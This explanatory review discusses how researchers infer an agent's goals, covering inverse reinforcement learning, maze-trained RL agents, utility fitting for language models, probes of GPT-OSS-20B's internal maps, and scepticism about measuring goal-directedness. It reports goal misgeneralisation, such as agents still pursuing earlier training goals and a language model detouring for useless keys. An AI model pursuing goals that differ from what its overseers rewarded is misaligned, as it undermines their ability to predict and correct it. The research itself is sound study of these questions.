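### What experiments can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent always acts optimally. Some ambiguity about the rewards remains even then, but part of it is harmless because, as with utilities, their scale and zero point don't affect behaviour. Amin and Singh also set aside constant rewards, which fit any behaviour because they make every action equally good.

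The rest of the ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. If a mouse runs to a corner that contains both cheese and a lamp, it could be after either one. An experimenter can find out which by putting them in different corners, just as house D showed the difference between the two buyers. If she can also control how likely each action is to lead to each state, she can use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method and have the agent choose between a middling state and gambles on the best and worst ones. Ten gambles, each halving the remaining range, would locate the middling state's reward to within about a thousandth of the distance between worst and best. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with full control over the environment can recover the whole reward function, up to scale and zero point, in a small number of experiments.

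These experiments can't distinguish a planner that perfectly maximises its reward from one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward, because the two behave identically in every environment. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that the planner maximises its reward perfectly.

A common compromise is to assume that the agent is noisily rational, meaning it chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. If the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, a smoker who buys cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten values buying them ln 9, or about 2.2, more than not buying them. Under this model, her one abstention is the mistake. If the nine purchases were the mistakes instead, the inferred goal is the opposite of her real one, and further purchases make the error larger.

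Researchers can add known biases to the model or try to learn the planner from data. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses the exact conditions under which the inferred reward is still usable despite an error in the assumed planner. This matters because no model of human planning is likely to be exactly right.

### Choosing between objects in a maze

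Researchers have extra evidence about the goals of artificial agents because they know how the agents were trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents, all small neural networks, to find coloured shapes in mazes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. In some runs, the maze also contained a distractor object that had no effect on the reward.

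Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and gave each agent 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs. The training did not require the agents to choose consistently between such objects.

To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

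P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

An object that scores 200 points more than another should win about 76% of the time. For this to hold, the agent's choices must be more than transitive. If an agent chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often, it must choose A over C six times as often.

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

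For each agent, 24 scores therefore summarise 276 comparisons fairly well, including comparisons not used to fit them. But the scores alone don't explain why an agent prefers one object to another. A high score could mean that reaching the object is the agent's goal, or just that its visual system picks the object out easily. Shape usually mattered more than colour, as earlier work on this kind of network would suggest. Black mattered least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

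### How training produces the scores

Brown and Young also tried to predict the agents' choices from their training alone. Their model gives each colour and shape a weight and adds the weights to get an object's value, as in the additive version of Dietrich and List's weighing relation. It then simulates training, which raises the weights of the goal's features until the agent reaches the goal reliably.

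In a simplified version, all weights start at 0, the network learns every feature equally fast, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. An agent that trains on a red diamond ends up with a weight of 1/2 for red and 1/2 for diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, the new goal already has a value of 1/2 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 1/2, split equally between the weights for red and cross.

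| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The second agent values crosses less than the first does, although both have just trained on red crosses. If it had to choose, it would prefer a red diamond, which it values at 1.25, to a red cross, which it values at 1. Training never corrected this because the agent never saw the two together.

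The real agents showed the same general pattern. When two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature became stronger, and the preference for the second goal's new feature stayed weaker than it would otherwise have been. Old preferences also survived, and an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

The full model lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared its predictions with the observed choices by relative entropy, counting "reached neither object" as a third outcome. Lower numbers are better:

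| What the prediction uses | All agents | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The second column is the better test because there the model predicted the results of a kind of training it hadn't seen. It did much better than assuming equal chances, and better than a version that uses only the last goal. Order made less difference than the worked example might suggest, partly because it matters mainly when the two goals share a feature.

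This partly explains the scores, including why an agent that last trained on red crosses might still pursue blue diamonds. A list of scores shows only the behaviour, not the reason for it. The explanation also gives some reason to reject the idea that these agents hate their goals and plan terribly, since training rewarded them for reaching those goals and they got better at it. But this relies on an assumption about how training shapes goals, and the continued pursuit of blue diamonds shows that an agent's goal needn't match its latest reward.

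Brown and Young use ten weights to describe behaviour, but they didn't look for those weights among the network's 4.8 million parameters. Their results also come from one type of network, one training method and one simple task, with a single run for each training history.

### Utilities for language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to language models. As Brown and Young describe it, the study analyses the preferences that models express over hypothetical scenarios and tries to infer the models' underlying values. If one set of utilities predicts many answers it wasn't fitted to, the answers have some structure, because random answers couldn't be predicted this way.

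But a researcher can't always tell from a set of utilities whether they reflect considered preferences or the way the questions were asked. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the researcher asks each question in both orders and averages the answers, the model appears exactly indifferent between every pair. A model that had no preference but was forced to choose would also end up with a utility for each option, so a forced answer doesn't show that the model already had a preference.

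A model's answers about hypothetical scenarios may also differ from what it does when it acts. To test this, researchers would need to give the model tasks with the same outcomes at stake. Even then, they couldn't simply apply Amin and Singh's method. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that the method assumes optimal choice and perfect generalisation to new environments, which language models are unlikely to satisfy.

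### Looking for a map and a plan

Arghal and colleagues told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square, one step at a time, on grids written out as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions or layouts.

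Some grids contained a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model always collected it and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

A utility function fitted to these choices would probably give keys some value. But the model might have valued only the goal and wrongly believed that it would need the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, because a mistaken belief and an extra desire can produce the same detour.

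The researchers therefore looked at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each grid square from these activations. One probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On grids where it got 75.7% right, a simpler linear probe got only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurry, but they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids.

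Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against these decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Some of those matches must be coincidences, though. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so many mistakes would also count as correct moves on a map with the goal in a random place. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, which suggests that the probe missed some of the information in the model.

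Other probes were trained to read the model's plan. After the model had reasoned about the problem, a probe could predict its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before it reasoned and 25% by guessing. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when a probe got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing.

A probe can read information that the model may not use. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a version of the grid in which the agent or goal had moved. If the model was using the information at that point in the network to choose its moves, the moves should have changed to match. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every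 layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer.

The study therefore gives reasonable evidence of a rough world-model but much weaker evidence of a goal model. The "goal" on the decoded map is a square that the prompt told the model to reach. The probes decoded the model's estimate of where that square was, but the study didn't probe for anything that would explain why the model was drawn to keys.

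### Separating desires from beliefs

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) designed the observer to distinguish desires from beliefs. They simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. On each trip, the pedestrian chose a kind of place, picked one that they thought was open, and took a nearly shortest path to it.

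A neural network was given part of each walk, along with earlier walks by the same person. One part estimated the person's desires and another their beliefs. A final part predicted the destination from these two estimates and the current path, with no other access to the earlier walks. Because the researchers had created the desires and beliefs, they could train the network on the correct ones, which an observer of real people doesn't have.

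Halfway through a walk, the network's top guess was right 36.3% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It did about as well on people it had never seen. A second, similar network learned from the same information about desires and beliefs but could also use the earlier walks directly to predict the destination. On full walks with new patterns of false belief, the first network was right 51.9% of the time and the second 43.6%, so having to go through desires and beliefs did not make the first network's predictions worse.

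The researchers could then edit either estimate without changing the other. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with a simple profile that wanted only one kind of place raised the predicted probability of going to that kind of place by an average of 34 percentage points. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed in the belief estimate lowered the predicted probability of that destination by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The 1.5-point drop was no longer clearly significant once the researchers allowed for repeated walks by the same person.

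The belief estimate was the weak part of the model. Removing it changed prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most pedestrians believed that most places were open, so the network had few examples of false beliefs to learn from.

A harder test was whether the edits predicted what a pedestrian would do. The researchers gave the simulated pedestrian the same new desires or beliefs and let it choose again. The network's top prediction matched the new choice in only 6% to 22% of cases, though its top five predictions included that choice in 33% to 47%. When pedestrians had many false beliefs, both rates were higher for desires than for beliefs.

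This shows that an observer can predict more from separate desires and beliefs than from a ranking of destinations. If someone stops going to a café, a ranking would put the café lower whether they no longer like coffee or think the café has closed. But only someone who thought it had closed should go back after seeing an "open" sign. The researchers built separate desires and beliefs into both the pedestrians and the network, so the study doesn't show that a trained agent would develop them, or that an observer could find them without the correct answers to learn from.

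### Is there a goal to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure an agent's goals objectively, whether from its behaviour or its internal states. Among behavioural approaches, they mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises for that goal.

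In the standard example, a mouse that heads straight for some cheese counts as wanting it, and one that wanders at random does not. Rajcic and Søgaard then take the cheese away, which makes every path equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse behaves just like one that is looking for it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the definition can be repaired for such cases. For example, Everitt and colleagues first measure what an agent is able to do and then how fully it uses those abilities for a task.

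They think a deeper problem is how to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or only the protein in the cheese. Adding a second mouse makes this harder, because each mouse's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Experiments could answer several of their questions about the mouse. A researcher could separate the cheese from its protein to see which part the mouse goes for, as they ask, or move the lamp away from the cheese, as in the earlier example. No finite set of experiments would rule out every alternative description of the goal, which is true of theories in general, but a description that correctly predicts the mouse's choice in a new situation is better supported than one that doesn't.

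Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking inside an agent for its goal because different systems can pursue the same goal in completely different ways, so there may be no common sign of it to find. They also argue that a goal need not be wholly inside the agent. A mouse might be searching for something yellow, and only the fact that cheese is yellow makes it a search for cheese. Brown and Young's agents are somewhat similar, since one trained on red diamonds may mostly be looking for red things.

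To support the argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, then tested whether probes could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence about goals because the networks sorted points into two groups and had no environment in which to pursue a goal. The probes were also applied to weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues probed the activations of a working model and found that what they could recover depended heavily on the probe.

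Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain activity in mice tracked progress through the steps of a task. They take this to mean that the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself to reach it. If so, a probe for a representation of the finished result could fail even though the mouse has an organised way of achieving it.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead, although they accept that existing measures may be useful in suitable settings. Simulations would reveal dangerous behaviour without anyone having to identify the goal behind it. But they only cover the situations somebody has thought to simulate, and one reason to want to know an agent's goal is to predict what it will do in other situations.

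A good answer to the sceptics would be an internal variable that controls what an agent pursues. Researchers would have to find it in some mazes, change it, and correctly predict where the agent would go in new ones. The agent should still avoid walls and take short routes, which would show that they had changed its goal and left its world-model alone. The idea is not far-fetched, since Brown and Young cite a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues that found circuits related to motivation in a maze-solving network. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by moving the goal in the activations, but their single-layer edits had no effect. Doering and colleagues could edit desires separately, but only in a network they had designed to allow it.
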